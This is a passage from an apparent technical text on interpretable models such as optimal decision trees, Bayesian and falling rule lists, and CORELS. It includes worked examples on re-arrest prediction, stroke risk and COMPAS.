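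Cut-offs also show what would change a prediction. In the re-arrest tree, a 24-year-old with two priors gets a yes now and a no after turning 25. Sometimes the reader has to check branches that the person's own path did not reach. A 22-year-old with five priors gets a yes at the root. With three priors the prediction would still be yes, because the age split would then apply, and only one prior or none would give a no. The tree gives no evidence that the changes that alter its prediction would also alter the person's actual risk.

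Like a rule list, a tree cannot add up weighted evidence. The re-arrest tree gives someone with four priors the same prediction as someone with fifteen, regardless of their other characteristics. A tree can imitate a weighted sum only by approximating its slope with many small steps. Van der Linden and colleagues generated artificial data from weighted sums and found that CART without a depth limit was more accurate than small optimal trees. With more data, though, its trees became much larger and only slightly more accurate.

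Every path starts at the root, so the root feature appears in every explanation, whether or not it matters for the case. In a tree for "(A and B) or (C and D)" that tests A first, a case with only C and D gets the explanation "A absent, C present, D present", although C and D are enough. Even an optimal tree can include such redundant conditions. Readers may also take the root for the most important feature, although a small change in the training data can put a different feature there.

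### Searching all trees

Cost-complexity pruning minimises its objective only over subtrees of the tree that CART happened to grow. Optimal methods minimise the same objective over all trees:

$$\min_{T}\; \frac{\text{errors}(T)}{n} + \lambda \cdot \text{leaves}(T).$$

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced GOSDT, which solves this problem by combining branch and bound with dynamic programming. Dynamic programming exploits the fact that, once a question has divided the cases, the best subtree for one side does not depend on the other side. Let $V(S)$ be the lowest possible cost for a group of cases $S$, and let $e(S)$ be the number of errors if the whole group becomes one leaf. Then

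$$V(S) = \min\left\{\lambda + \frac{e(S)}{n},\;\; \min_{f}\,\big[V(S_f) + V(S_{\text{not } f})\big]\right\},$$

where $f$ runs over the possible questions and $S_f$ contains the cases for which the answer is yes. The group either becomes a leaf or takes the best available question.

The same group turns up many times during the search. For example, asking "over 3 priors" and then "under 25" selects the same people as asking the two questions in reverse order. GOSDT identifies a group by its members, not by the conditions that led to it, so it also detects when unrelated conditions happen to select the same people. Among the twelve people above, "priors over 6" and "age over 46" both select only the 50-year-old, and GOSDT solves that group once.

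GOSDT uses bounds to skip most of the remaining work. The lowest objective value for a group is at least $\lambda$, since the group needs at least one leaf, plus the errors that no tree can avoid because some cases have identical features and different outcomes. It is at most $\lambda + e(S)/n$, the value if the group is left as a single leaf. If the lower bounds for the two sides of one question add up to more than the upper bounds for the two sides of another, GOSDT can discard the first question without solving either side.

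For the twelve people, you can prove by hand that CART's tree is optimal. With $\lambda = 0.05$, its objective value is 0.20. A tree with a lower value would need two leaves with at most one error, or three leaves with none. The best single question leaves two errors, and no three-leaf tree classifies all twelve people correctly. In the exclusive-or example, the four-leaf tree has a value of 0.20 and CART's eight-leaf tree has a value of 0.40.

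If users stop GOSDT early, it reports the optimality gap. CART does not, which is a problem for a baseline. Rudin and colleagues note that when a CART tree does badly against a black box, nobody can tell whether the cause is the tree form or the search. In their example, the artificial benchmark Monk 2, CART's tree had 16 leaves and 69.4% test accuracy, while GOSDT's had 9 leaves and 73.2%.

The certificate applies only to trees built from the splits that the search considered. GOSDT works with yes/no columns, so a numerical feature becomes one column per cut-off, and the search slows down as the number of columns grows. Some methods save time by ignoring cut-offs between neighbouring cases with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues construct a dataset where this shortcut lowers the best achievable training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

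A search over whole trees can also handle goals that have no good greedy splitting rule. For example, GOSDT can maximise AUC, and *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) adds constraints that limit differences in predictions or error rates between groups.

### Faster searches

The number of possible trees grows exponentially with depth, so most recent work tries to speed up the search. An early approach used guesses from a more complex model. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) reports that GOSDT with such guesses reached similar test accuracy to a commercial optimal-tree product in less time on COMPAS and a loan dataset.

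Babbar and colleagues' method, SPLIT, searches fully near the root and greedily near the leaves. They had found that in large sets of near-optimal trees, the questions near the leaves were usually the ones a greedy algorithm would have picked. For trees with up to five questions on a path, SPLIT considers every combination of questions for the top two levels and assumes greedy choices below. It then replaces the greedy parts with optimal subtrees. On data about bicycle rentals, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT, with similar results on held-out data.

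A quicker variant, LicketySPLIT, looks only one question ahead. For each possible root, it works out what greedy learning would build underneath, then keeps the best root and repeats the process on both sides. This solves the exclusive-or example because greedy learning builds a perfect tree below A but not below C. LicketySPLIT usually took about a second on the bicycle data. Neither variant guarantees an optimal tree, but SPLIT's training objective is never worse than that of a greedy entropy-based tree under the same limits. Older lookahead methods lacked this guarantee and sometimes produced worse trees than plain greedy learning.

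The algorithm in *Branches* (Chaouki, Read and Bifet, 2024) also proves its trees optimal, but it searches in a different order, always extending the partial tree that currently looks most promising. It needs no depth limit. On Monk 1, another artificial benchmark, it took 146 steps and 0.05 seconds, while GOSDT took 83,928 steps and 3.05 seconds. But GOSDT was somewhat faster on two datasets, and on the mushroom data STreeD, the exact solver that van der Linden and colleagues use, finished in 11 seconds, while Branches and GOSDT ran out of time after five minutes. Branches had already found the best mushroom tree by then but had not proved it optimal.

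When two exact methods with the same objective both finish, their trees score equally well on that objective. Greater speed extends exact search to more data. Van der Linden and colleagues report that STreeD needs only seconds for trees of depth four with 100 yes/no features and 100,000 cases, but more than two hours with 300 features.

### How much better optimal trees are

Earlier studies disagreed about whether optimal trees beat CART, and van der Linden and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to depth limits. Bertsimas and Dunn limited both methods to the same depth and reported that optimal trees gained one to two percentage points in test accuracy. Zharmagambetov and colleagues often found CART ahead, but they let greedy trees grow to depth 30 and gave GOSDT such a high leaf penalty that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any dataset.

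On their own 109 datasets, van der Linden and colleagues compared optimal trees with CART, tuning both and running CART with and without a depth limit. With the same depth limit, optimal trees were more accurate by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. CART without a limit was marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were about five times as large.

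Even with more data, CART needed larger trees than the optimal method to reach similar accuracy. On artificial data from a tree with eight leaves, both methods reached 100% accuracy with enough cases, but CART used eleven leaves. Limited to the true tree's depth, CART levelled off at 98% accuracy. On a dataset about electricity prices, with 10,000 training cases, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the optimal tree had eight leaves and CART's had more than a hundred.

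Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees were consistently more accurate than CART trees of the same depth when tree size was tuned. Without tuning, the optimal trees overfit small datasets. Some researchers had worried about this because a thorough search has more chances to find accidental patterns. The optimal trees did best when the search maximised training accuracy directly, and significantly worse when it minimised Gini impurity. Impurity helps a greedy algorithm choose questions that improve accuracy later in the tree, but a full search doesn't need that help.

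Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, found a smaller difference using trees that can pass difficult cases to a black box. They compared an exact search based on Branches with two modified versions of CART on 15 datasets. The three methods' error rates were within 0.6 points of one another on average. Gaps reached 10.9 points on some small datasets, but no method was consistently ahead. This is weaker evidence about ordinary trees, because the black box can make up for a badly chosen question by taking over the cases the tree gets wrong.

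The main advantage of optimal trees is that they match the accuracy of a deep CART tree with far fewer leaves, which matters when people have to read them. A gain of one or two points in accuracy would hardly justify the extra computation alone, since a deep CART tree does as well.

### Trees with richer questions

Another way to shrink a tree is to let each question do more. The re-arrest tree asks about priors twice, once for "over 3" and again for "2 or 3". With a three-way question at the root, it needs only two questions:

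```
priors?
    0 or 1:  predict NO
    2 or 3:  age under 25?
                 yes: predict YES
                 no:  predict NO
    over 3:  predict YES
```

Branches can build trees whose questions have more than two answers. On the mushroom data, one such question gave the same 98.5% training accuracy as three yes/no questions. But a question with many answers also creates many leaves, and the Branches objective counts only questions.

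Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, go further and let each question divide a single feature at several points. A question could send very low and very high body temperatures down one branch and normal ones down the other. An ordinary tree needs two questions for that, and must repeat any later questions for abnormal temperatures on two branches. On a small artificial dataset, their tree needs two questions where an ordinary tree needs six. Readers see each question as a chart of which values go down each branch.

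The number of questions understates how hard these trees are to read, because a question with five cut-offs takes more effort than a question with one. The greedy algorithm in the 2025 paper gave limited control over this effort. *Literati* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2026) replaces it with an exact search that penalises each question and each point where the chart switches branches. On 24 datasets, the new method had higher training and test accuracy than other leading tree methods. To keep the search manageable, it takes its candidate cut-offs from small CART trees, so its trees are optimal only among those that use these cut-offs.

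Some decision trees test a weighted sum of several features at each split, which lets them weigh evidence in a way that ordinary trees can't. Upadhya and Cohen consider these trees hard to interpret on most datasets, unless each sum has only two features and a reader can see the split as a line on a plot.

In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) keep the questions simple and control the shape of the tree instead. They penalise every question whose two answers both lead to further questions. The re-arrest tree has no such question, while the exclusive-or tree has one, at its root. As the penalty rises, the search moves towards one-sided trees, which are rule lists with one condition per rule. The method also requires higher-risk leaves to come earlier on any path, so that the most urgent cases get a prediction after the fewest questions.

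## Bayesian rule lists

Exact tree searches build their models from single-condition questions. A line in a rule list can combine several conditions, and a table with thousands of features offers millions of combinations. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, deal with this in two stages. They first collect a pool of candidate antecedents, the pre-mined rules, and then look for the best selection and order. Each line of the finished list gives a probability instead of a plain yes or no. Their list for survival on the Titanic has three rules and a default:

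```
if male and adult, survival probability 21%
else if third class, 44%
else if first class, 96%
else 88%
```

The method is Bayesian, so it assigns a probability to every possible list. The prior is a list's probability before the algorithm uses the outcomes. The posterior is its probability afterwards, and is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, a measure of how well the list fits the training data.

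### Collecting the antecedents

A standard algorithm called FP-Growth finds the candidate antecedents, which are all the combinations of feature values that apply to enough training cases and have few enough conditions. Any other mining algorithm with the same limits would find the same candidates. An antecedent that applies to very few people never becomes a candidate, however strongly it predicts the outcome.

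When an outcome such as stroke is rare, a combination can be common among patients who had it but uncommon among patients in general. In *An Interpretable Stroke Prediction Model using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, a 2013 working paper on an earlier version of the method, Letham, Rudin and colleagues therefore mine the cases with and without the outcome separately.

The pool of antecedents limits overfitting as well as computation. Letham and colleagues point out that lists drawn from it have the same capacity to fit arbitrary outcomes as a linear model with one feature per antecedent, so they expect the two to generalise about equally well.

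### Scoring a list

The prior describes how to draw a list at random. First draw the number of rules $m$. For each rule, draw the number of conditions $c$, and then pick any unused antecedent of that size with equal probability. Both numbers follow Poisson distributions, truncated to the values that the pool allows:

$$p(m) \propto \frac{\lambda^m}{m!}, \qquad p(c) \propto \frac{\eta^c}{c!}.$$

The user sets $\lambda$ to roughly the desired number of rules and $\eta$ to roughly the desired number of conditions per rule. With $\lambda = 3$, the prior probability that a list has two rules is 22%, the same as for three rules, and the probability that it has six is 5%. With $\eta = 1$ and at most two conditions per rule, a rule has one condition with prior probability two thirds.

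For the likelihood, each training case counts only on the first line that applies to it. Letham and colleagues treat every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible for each line in advance. A line with $y$ yes-cases and $n$ no-cases then contributes the factor

$$\frac{y!\,n!}{(y+n+1)!}.$$

This is the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet-multinomial formula, which also handles three or more outcomes. Four yes-cases on one line contribute 1/5, while two yes-cases and two no-cases contribute 1/30. Splitting the four yes-cases evenly between two lines gives 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so an unnecessary rule lowers the likelihood even before the prior penalises it.

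The original re-arrest list sorts the twelve people from the section on trees into three lines, with four yes-cases, two yes-cases and six no-cases. Its likelihood is therefore 1/5 × 1/3 × 1/7 = 1/105. A list with only a default rule puts all twelve people on one line and has a likelihood of 1/12,012, so the re-arrest list's likelihood is about 114 times as high.

The prior works against it. Suppose that the pool has ten antecedents with one condition and thirty with two, with $\lambda = 3$ and $\eta = 1$. Relative to the empty list, the prior probability of the re-arrest list is

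$$\frac{3^2}{2!}\times\left(\frac23\times\frac1{10}\right)\times\left(\frac13\times\frac1{30}\right)=\frac1{300}.$$

Since 114/300 is 0.38, the empty list remains more probable. Twelve people are too few to justify picking two particular rules out of forty. If the data contained each person twice, the re-arrest list would fit about 116,000 times as well as the empty list, and its posterior probability would be 385 times as high.

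### Sampling lists and choosing one

A pool of 2,200 antecedents allows about $10^{20}$ different lists of six rules, too many to score, so the algorithm samples them. It starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes moving a rule to another position, adding a rule from the pool or removing a rule. It normally accepts a change that raises the posterior, and accepts one that lowers the posterior with a probability that depends on how much worse the new list is. In the long run, the time it spends on each list is proportional to that list's posterior probability.

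Letham and colleagues run three such chains from different starting points, discard the first half of each and check that the chains agree.

The single most probable list can be unusually short, because there are many more long lists than short ones and so each long list has a smaller prior probability. Letham and colleagues therefore calculate the average length and the average number of conditions per rule across the sampled lists. Their final model is the most probable sampled list that matches both averages after rounding.

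They also test a predictor that averages the predictions of all the sampled lists. They call this classifier "no longer interpretable" and suggest showing users a few of the sampled lists as example explanations. However, each list would be only a surrogate for the average and could give a different prediction.

### A probability and its interval

Once the list is fixed, each line's probability comes from its counts. With $y$ yes-cases and $n$ no-cases, it is

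$$\frac{y+1}{y+n+2}.$$

*Falling Rule Lists* (Wang and Rudin, 2014) gives a list for breast tumours whose first rule covers 230 patients aged 60 or over with an irregularly shaped mass. The tumour was malignant in 196 of them, or 85.2%. The posterior for the probability of malignancy under this rule is a Beta distribution with parameters 197 and 35. Its mean is 197/232, or 84.9%, and its 95% credible interval, the middle 95% of the distribution, runs from about 80% to 89%. With a tenth of the patients, 20 malignant tumours out of 23, the mean would be 84% and the interval would run from 68% to 95%.

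The interval is conditional on the list, so it does not include the uncertainty about whether this rule belongs there. It is probably somewhat too narrow, because the same patient data determined both the rules and the counts.

### Predicting strokes

Letham and colleagues built the method to improve on CHADS2, a hand-made score for stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. CHADS2 gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or a similar event. Little evidence supports the risk estimates for its highest scores. According to the 2013 working paper, the study that estimated the risk for each score followed 1,733 patients, of whom 94 had a stroke. Only five patients had the maximum score of 6.

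The new study used insurance records for 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, 1,786 of whom had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. The features were age, sex and 4,146 drugs and medical conditions. Letham and colleagues describe this as over 6,000 times as much data as the CHADS2 study used, but that figure multiplies patients by features. The new study had only about seven times as many patients.

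They divided the patients into five parts, or folds, and tested on each part a model learned from the other four. The pool held about 2,200 antecedents with one or two conditions, and they set $\lambda$ to 3 and $\eta$ to 1. The chosen list had seven lines in every fold, counting the default, and many antecedents recurred. The data had clearly outweighed the prior, which gave six rules only a 5% chance. One fold produced this list:

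| Condition | Stroke risk within a year | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and age over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| Otherwise, cerebrovascular disorder (an earlier stroke) | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| Otherwise, transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| Otherwise, narrowed or blocked carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
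| Otherwise, altered consciousness, and age over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
| Otherwise, age 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| Otherwise | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

A short 2013 conference paper with the same title as the working paper usefully extends this format by printing, next to each line, the average risk of all patients who reach it. The last rule in its list covers patients aged 60 or under. Their risk is 3.7%, compared with 7.4% for all patients who reach that rule, so a reader can see that the rule identifies people at low risk.

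The table shows the mean AUC over the five folds. Letham and colleagues also repeated the study separately for women and men. A random forest is a black box that averages hundreds of trees.

| Model | All patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Bayesian rule list | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| CART | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.581 |
| Lasso logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.739 |
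| Random forest | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.773 |
| Average of all sampled lists | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.778 |

The single list beat CHADS2 and CART on the full set of patients, but its lead over CHADS2 among men was much smaller than the variation between folds. The list also had an advantage because it was trained on the same database that supplied the test patients, while CHADS2 was developed elsewhere. An extended version of CHADS2 with three more risk factors scored 0.677, worse than the original.

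Averaging the sampled lists matched the random forest, so most of the difference between the single list and the forest came from choosing one list.

Letham and colleagues call CART and C5.0, another greedy tree learner, the only other interpretable classifiers in the comparison. That leaves out the lasso, which had a higher AUC than the single list and trained in about three seconds, compared with 21 minutes for the list. A lasso model with eight weights would be as readable as the list, but one with 300 would not. Letham and colleagues do not report how many weights were non-zero, and they chose the penalty by predictive performance without capping the number of features, so there could have been many. The study therefore gives good evidence that the list beats a greedy tree, but it does not compare the list with a weighted sum of similar size.

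### Recovering a known rule

Tic-tac-toe is a test with a known answer. The data contain every possible final board, and the outcome is whether the player with the X's won. There are eight ways to win, so a list of eight rules with three conditions each classifies every board correctly.

The Bayesian rule list found these eight rules in all five folds and had a mean test accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.98 for the lasso, 0.94 for C5.0 and 0.90 for CART. A tree can express the rule, but only by repeating many questions on different branches, as it does for "(A and B) or (C and D)".

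The test favoured the rule list because Letham and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 8 and $\eta$ to 3, matching the number of winning lines and the number of squares in each. In a less tailored test, they generated outcomes from random five-rule lists over a pool of 100 rules. As the number of cases rose from 100 to 5,000, the sampled lists became steadily more similar to the true one.

### Faster searches

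*Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists* (Yang, Rudin and Seltzer, 2016) keeps the prior and likelihood of the original Bayesian rule lists but searches only for the most probable list. It stores each antecedent as a string of bits, one per training case, so that fast logical operations can find the cases a rule catches. When a rule changes, the program recalculates only that rule and those below it. The new code was more than a hundred times faster than the original.

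They also prove two bounds, one of which limits the length of the best list. For example, with ten features, $\lambda = 3$ and 100 cases of each outcome, that list can have at most about 36 rules.

The other bound rules out lists by how they begin. Suppose each person in the re-arrest data is counted twice and a list's first rule is "if age under 30". That line holds eight yes-cases and four no-cases. The best possible continuation would put the four remaining yes-cases on one line and the eight remaining no-cases on another. Even then, the prior (relative to the empty list's) times the likelihood is at most 1.0 in a million, while the re-arrest list scores 5.7 in a million, so the search can discard every list that starts with this rule. Yang and colleagues apply this check to the first rule each time the search restarts, and in some cases it made the search ten times faster.

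On census data from 45,000 people, used to predict whether a person's income is over $50,000, the search for a Bayesian rule list took 18 seconds, while CART took under a second. The list had a higher AUC than CART, which reached about the same AUC only when it was tuned on the test data. However, the published list has eighteen rules, so a person who matches none of them gets a prediction only after eighteen checks.

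In tic-tac-toe, the rule list from one fold contained the eight winning lines for X. The list from another fold contained the eight winning lines for O and predicted a win for X by default, which is wrong for drawn games. Both lists are short and easy to follow, but they describe the game in terms of different players' wins.

Yang and colleagues' program does not prove that its final list is the best. They expect that it often is, but note that proving this is much harder for lists that predict probabilities than for lists that make yes/no predictions.

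### Making the risks fall

The lines of a Bayesian rule list need not be in order of risk. In the stroke list, the risk rises from 15.8% to 16.0% between the fourth and fifth lines, which is well within the uncertainty. It also rises from 4.6% to 8.7% between the last two lines, whose intervals do not overlap. Patients over 70 with none of the listed conditions come last, although their risk is nearly twice that of the younger patients on the line above.

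That last rise can be removed without changing any prediction by ending the list with "else if age over 70, 8.7%; else 4.6%". Wang and Rudin's falling rule lists require the risk never to rise from one line to the next. The odds on each line equal the odds on the next line times a factor of at least 1. In their tumour list, the last three lines have risks of 40%, 26% and 10%, so the odds are 0.66, 0.35 and 0.12 and the factors are about 1.9 and 3. The prior gives zero probability to factors below 1, so the search can never return a list in which the risk rises.

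The order of rules in a falling list helps users who mainly need to find high-risk cases, because they can stop reading after the first few rules. Wang and Rudin fitted a falling list to data on about 8,000 hospital patients to predict readmission within 30 days. Its first three rules cover 17% of the patients but, according to the figures in the list, 56% of the readmissions.

Falling rule lists had a mean AUC of 0.80 on held-out patients, compared with 0.82 for logistic regression, 0.79 for a random forest and 0.52 for CART. CART's result is barely better than chance, and Wang and Rudin describe tuning for logistic regression but not for CART, so the comparison with CART means little. On four public datasets, the falling rule lists had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.95, which were 0.03 to 0.06 lower than those of logistic regression.

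The falling order also excludes some compact lists. The seven-rule list for "at least three of five" in the first section depends on early rules that predict no. A falling list has to put its yes rules first, so it needs all ten of them.

Chen and Rudin's *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (2017) replaces the Bayesian search with one that builds lists from randomly chosen rules and uses bounds to skip bad candidates. It also offers "softly" falling lists, which penalise a rise in risk instead of forbidding it. Babbar and colleagues point out that neither this method nor Wang and Rudin's can prove that its list is the best, and that both depend on pre-mined rules.

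Babbar and colleagues' falling trees need no pre-mined rules. Under the falling condition, if one answer to a question leads to a leaf and the other leads to further questions, the leaf's risk must be at least as high as that of every leaf below the other answer.

The re-arrest tree breaks the falling condition. Its age split sends people aged 25 or over straight to a "no" leaf, while some younger people reach a "yes" leaf further down. The re-arrest list satisfies the condition because "age under 25 and priors 2 or 3" is a single antecedent. A tree has to test the two conditions one after the other, and whichever comes first creates an early low-risk leaf. The tree can avoid that leaf only with further splits on both sides.

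Babbar and colleagues compared two kinds of falling trees on 21 datasets. One kind had a small penalty for branching, and the other had a penalty heavy enough to turn the trees into lists. The branching trees had lower test error on 18 datasets and higher error on two. On the census income data, the error was 20% with branching and 29% without. On 20 of the 21 datasets, the lists needed fewer questions to reach a prediction for positive cases. These lists had only one condition per rule, though, so the accuracy gap would probably be smaller for lists whose rules can combine conditions.

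## Certifiably optimal rule lists

For lists that make yes/no predictions, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS) supplies the proof of optimality that Yang and colleagues' program lacks. Angelino and colleagues developed it and used it to find the re-arrest list. Like the Bayesian methods, CORELS takes its antecedents from a pre-mined pool. It then looks for the list $d$ that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a fixed price for each rule:

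$$R(d) = \frac{\text{errors}(d)}{n} + \lambda K,$$

where $K$ is the number of rules, not counting the default. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth having only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases.

On the twelve people from the section on trees, the re-arrest list makes no errors, so its CORELS objective is $2\lambda$. The objective is $\tfrac{2}{12} + \lambda$ for its first rule alone and $\tfrac{6}{12}$ for a default rule alone. CORELS therefore prefers the full list whenever $\lambda$ is below 1/6. The Bayesian posterior favoured the empty list on the same data, partly because the Bayesian prior penalises a rule more when it is picked from a larger pool. The CORELS penalty per rule does not depend on the size of the pool, although a larger pool offers more accidental patterns, so the user has to allow for pool size when choosing $\lambda$.

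### How the search rules out lists

CORELS builds lists from the top down. A prefix is the start of a list, without its default rule. Each rule in a prefix predicts the more common outcome among the training cases it catches, and rules added further down cannot change those predictions. The prefix's mistakes are therefore permanent. At best, the later rules classify every remaining case correctly, so no list that begins with the prefix can have an objective below

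$$b = \frac{\text{errors made by the prefix}}{n} + \lambda K.$$

Suppose the best list so far has an objective of 0.35, $\lambda$ is 0.01, and a two-rule prefix already misclassifies 34% of the training cases. The prefix's bound is 0.34 + 0.02 = 0.36, so CORELS discards it and every list that begins with it. With 122 antecedents, this one comparison removes 120 three-rule prefixes, 14,280 four-rule prefixes and about 1.7 million five-rule prefixes.

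The search starts from the empty prefix and extends each unpruned prefix with every unused antecedent. When no prefixes remain, the certificate of optimality is complete. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) notes that the order in which CORELS explores prefixes affects its speed but not the final objective, given enough time and memory.

Four further bounds remove prefixes that pass this first test.

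The lookahead bound adds the penalty for one more rule, because any longer list has at least one more. If the two-rule prefix is wrong on only 32.5% of cases, its bound is 0.345, which is below 0.35. CORELS checks the list made of this prefix and a default rule, but it doesn't extend the prefix, because every extension would have an objective of at least 0.355.

The support bounds set a minimum size for each rule. Deleting a rule lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ and, at worst, misclassifies every case the rule got right. So every rule in an optimal list correctly classifies at least a share $\lambda$ of the training cases. With 6,217 cases and $\lambda = 0.005$, that means at least 32 people. Antecedents that apply to fewer people can be left out of the pool without losing the optimal list.

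The permutation bound lets CORELS keep only the ordering with the lowest bound for each set of antecedents, because every ordering leaves the same people for later rules. For 1,000 antecedents and lists of up to ten rules, this cuts the maximum number of prefixes by a factor of about 360,000. The same argument applies to prefixes with different antecedents that catch the same people. GOSDT, the tree search, merges such groups, but CORELS detects only reorderings.

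The equivalent-points bound, like GOSDT's lower bound, counts the errors that no model can avoid because some cases have identical features but different outcomes. CORELS adds up these errors among the cases the prefix has not yet captured. A two-rule prefix that is wrong on 15% of cases has a basic bound of 0.17. If unavoidable errors among the uncaptured cases make up another 18% of all cases, the bound rises to 0.35, and the lookahead step raises it to 0.36.

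Angelino and colleagues measured how much each bound helped by switching it off. They used the re-arrest data, with 122 antecedents, and records of New York police stops, with 46 antecedents. The full program took about a minute on each dataset.

| Bound switched off | Slowdown, re-arrest data | Slowdown, police stops |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Lookahead | 13 times | 1.6 times |
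| Permutation | 8 times | over 68 times |
| Equivalent points | over 180 times | 3.8 times |

The equivalent-points bound matters so much for predicting re-arrest because the features are coarse. They allow at most 320 combinations of values for more than 6,000 people, which means many people have identical features. Without this bound, the search used about 250 gigabytes of memory and still did not finish.

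With all the bounds in place, CORELS examined 28 million prefixes in 36 seconds on a laptop. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking every prefix of up to ten rules would take 21 million years, and that CORELS would have needed 13.5 days on a computer from 1984, the year the CART book was published, which helps explain why greedy learning became standard.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate proves that no list built from the given antecedents has a lower objective on the given training cases at the chosen $\lambda$. Changing the antecedents, the training cases or $\lambda$ can change the optimal list.

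With $\lambda = 0.02$, the optimal re-arrest list is just "if priors over 3, yes; else no". With $\lambda = 0.005$ and only age and priors as features, it is the familiar two-rule list. When Angelino and colleagues kept the same $\lambda$ but added sex, juvenile offences and finer age bands, the most common result was:

```
if age 18-20 and male, predict yes
else if age 21-22 and priors 2 or 3, predict yes
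else if priors over 3, predict yes
else predict no
```

Each of these lists is certifiably optimal for its own pool and penalty. The researchers chose the age bands by hand, and the pool had no antecedents with more than two conditions. The certificate doesn't cover lists with other cut-offs or three-condition rules, which could be better. It also doesn't rule out other lists whose objective is the same or almost as low.

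The proof also gives no guarantee for new cases. This mattered little on the re-arrest data, where no method's average training accuracy was more than about one percentage point above its test accuracy. The gap could be larger on data with fewer cases or with a larger pool.

The objective weights false positives and false negatives equally, which is rarely what a user wants. In the police records, officers found a weapon in only 3% to 5% of searches, so a list that always predicted no would have had a very low error. Angelino and colleagues duplicated the weapon cases to make them about half of the training rows. The certificates for lists trained on these rows therefore apply to data in which a missed weapon counts roughly twenty to thirty times as much as a needless search.

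Optimal lists are predictive, not causal. The rule "priors over 3" identifies people with a higher rate of re-arrest, but it doesn't estimate how detention or supervision would change that rate. The certificate doesn't cover fairness either. When Angelino and colleagues included race in the pool, no optimal list used it, but lists learned without race still wrongly flagged Black people much more often than white people.

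### Predicting re-arrest

The main comparison used 6,907 people from Broward County, of whom 46% were re-arrested within two years. Predicting that no one would be re-arrested would be right 54% of the time. Over ten folds, the CORELS lists had a mean test accuracy of 66.5%. COMPAS had an accuracy of 66.0% when Angelino and colleagues counted scores of 5 or more, on its scale of 1 to 10, as predictions of re-arrest. The standard deviation between folds was almost two percentage points, so the half-point difference is negligible.

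They also tested logistic regression, support vector machines, AdaBoost, random forests, CART, Bayesian rule lists, C4.5 (a greedy tree learner that preceded C5.0) and RIPPER, which grows and prunes rules greedily. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

The methods are about equally accurate here, so model size is the more interesting comparison. CORELS produced lists of three or four rules at the setting used for the main test. Angelino and colleagues plotted accuracy against size for CORELS, CART, C4.5, RIPPER and Bayesian lists at several settings, and found that CORELS could produce short lists without losing accuracy. On the police data, C4.5 produced large trees at every setting they tried.

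The size comparison slightly favours lists, however. On the re-arrest data, Angelino and colleagues allowed up to two conditions per antecedent for CORELS and the Bayesian lists, the two methods that use pre-mined rules, but only single conditions for the other methods. They measured size in leaves, so "age 18–20 and male" adds one leaf to a list, although a tree needs two splits to test it.

### What matching COMPAS shows

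Angelino and colleagues conclude that "it is not clear what value COMPAS scores possess". Their rule lists need only age, sex and criminal record, while COMPAS requires answers to more than 130 questions. Any of these answers could be wrong, and many are hard to verify, such as how often the person has barely enough money to get by. Angelino and colleagues point out that even a public score with nine factors has been miscalculated in serious criminal trials.

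Dressel and Farid later supported the finding about accuracy when they matched the accuracy of COMPAS with a logistic regression on age and prior convictions. Angelino and colleagues object that this model needs a calculator, but that is a weak argument for lists over linear models in general, since the re-arrest rule is also a points score with weights of 2, 1 and 1.

The comparison with COMPAS has two limitations. CORELS learned from nine tenths of the same county's records, while COMPAS was not fitted to them. The Bayesian stroke list had a similar advantage over CHADS2. The test also reduced a ten-level score to a yes or no, which discards information used by anyone who treats a 5 differently from a 10. A CORELS list, however, doesn't provide a risk estimate unless someone calculates the share of yes-cases on each line. The experiment is good evidence that the extra questions did not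 improve yes/no predictions in Broward County. Showing that the full scale adds nothing would also require comparing ranking and calibration, and testing whether simple models can replace black boxes more generally would require many datasets.

A second dispute is about race. ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased because it gave more false alarms for Black defendants and missed more white defendants who were later re-arrested. The CORELS lists have nearly the same pattern without using race. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this pattern could come from age and criminal history, because Black people in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white people.

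This is a reasonable objection to concluding from unequal error rates that COMPAS must use race. But like ProPublica's approximation, it doesn't show how COMPAS itself works.

It also leaves open whether either model is fair. Angelino and colleagues say only that their analysis does not indicate racial bias in COMPAS if a model may consider age and criminal history. Critics who think that criminal records partly reflect where police make arrests would reject that condition. They would object to "priors over 3" in a list as much as in COMPAS, though in the list they can see the rule.

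### Finding weapons in police stops

The second application was predicting whether a police search would find a weapon. Angelino and colleagues used 325,800 New York stops from 2008 to 2012 in which officers suspected weapon possession and frisked or searched the person. The searches found 10,885 weapons.

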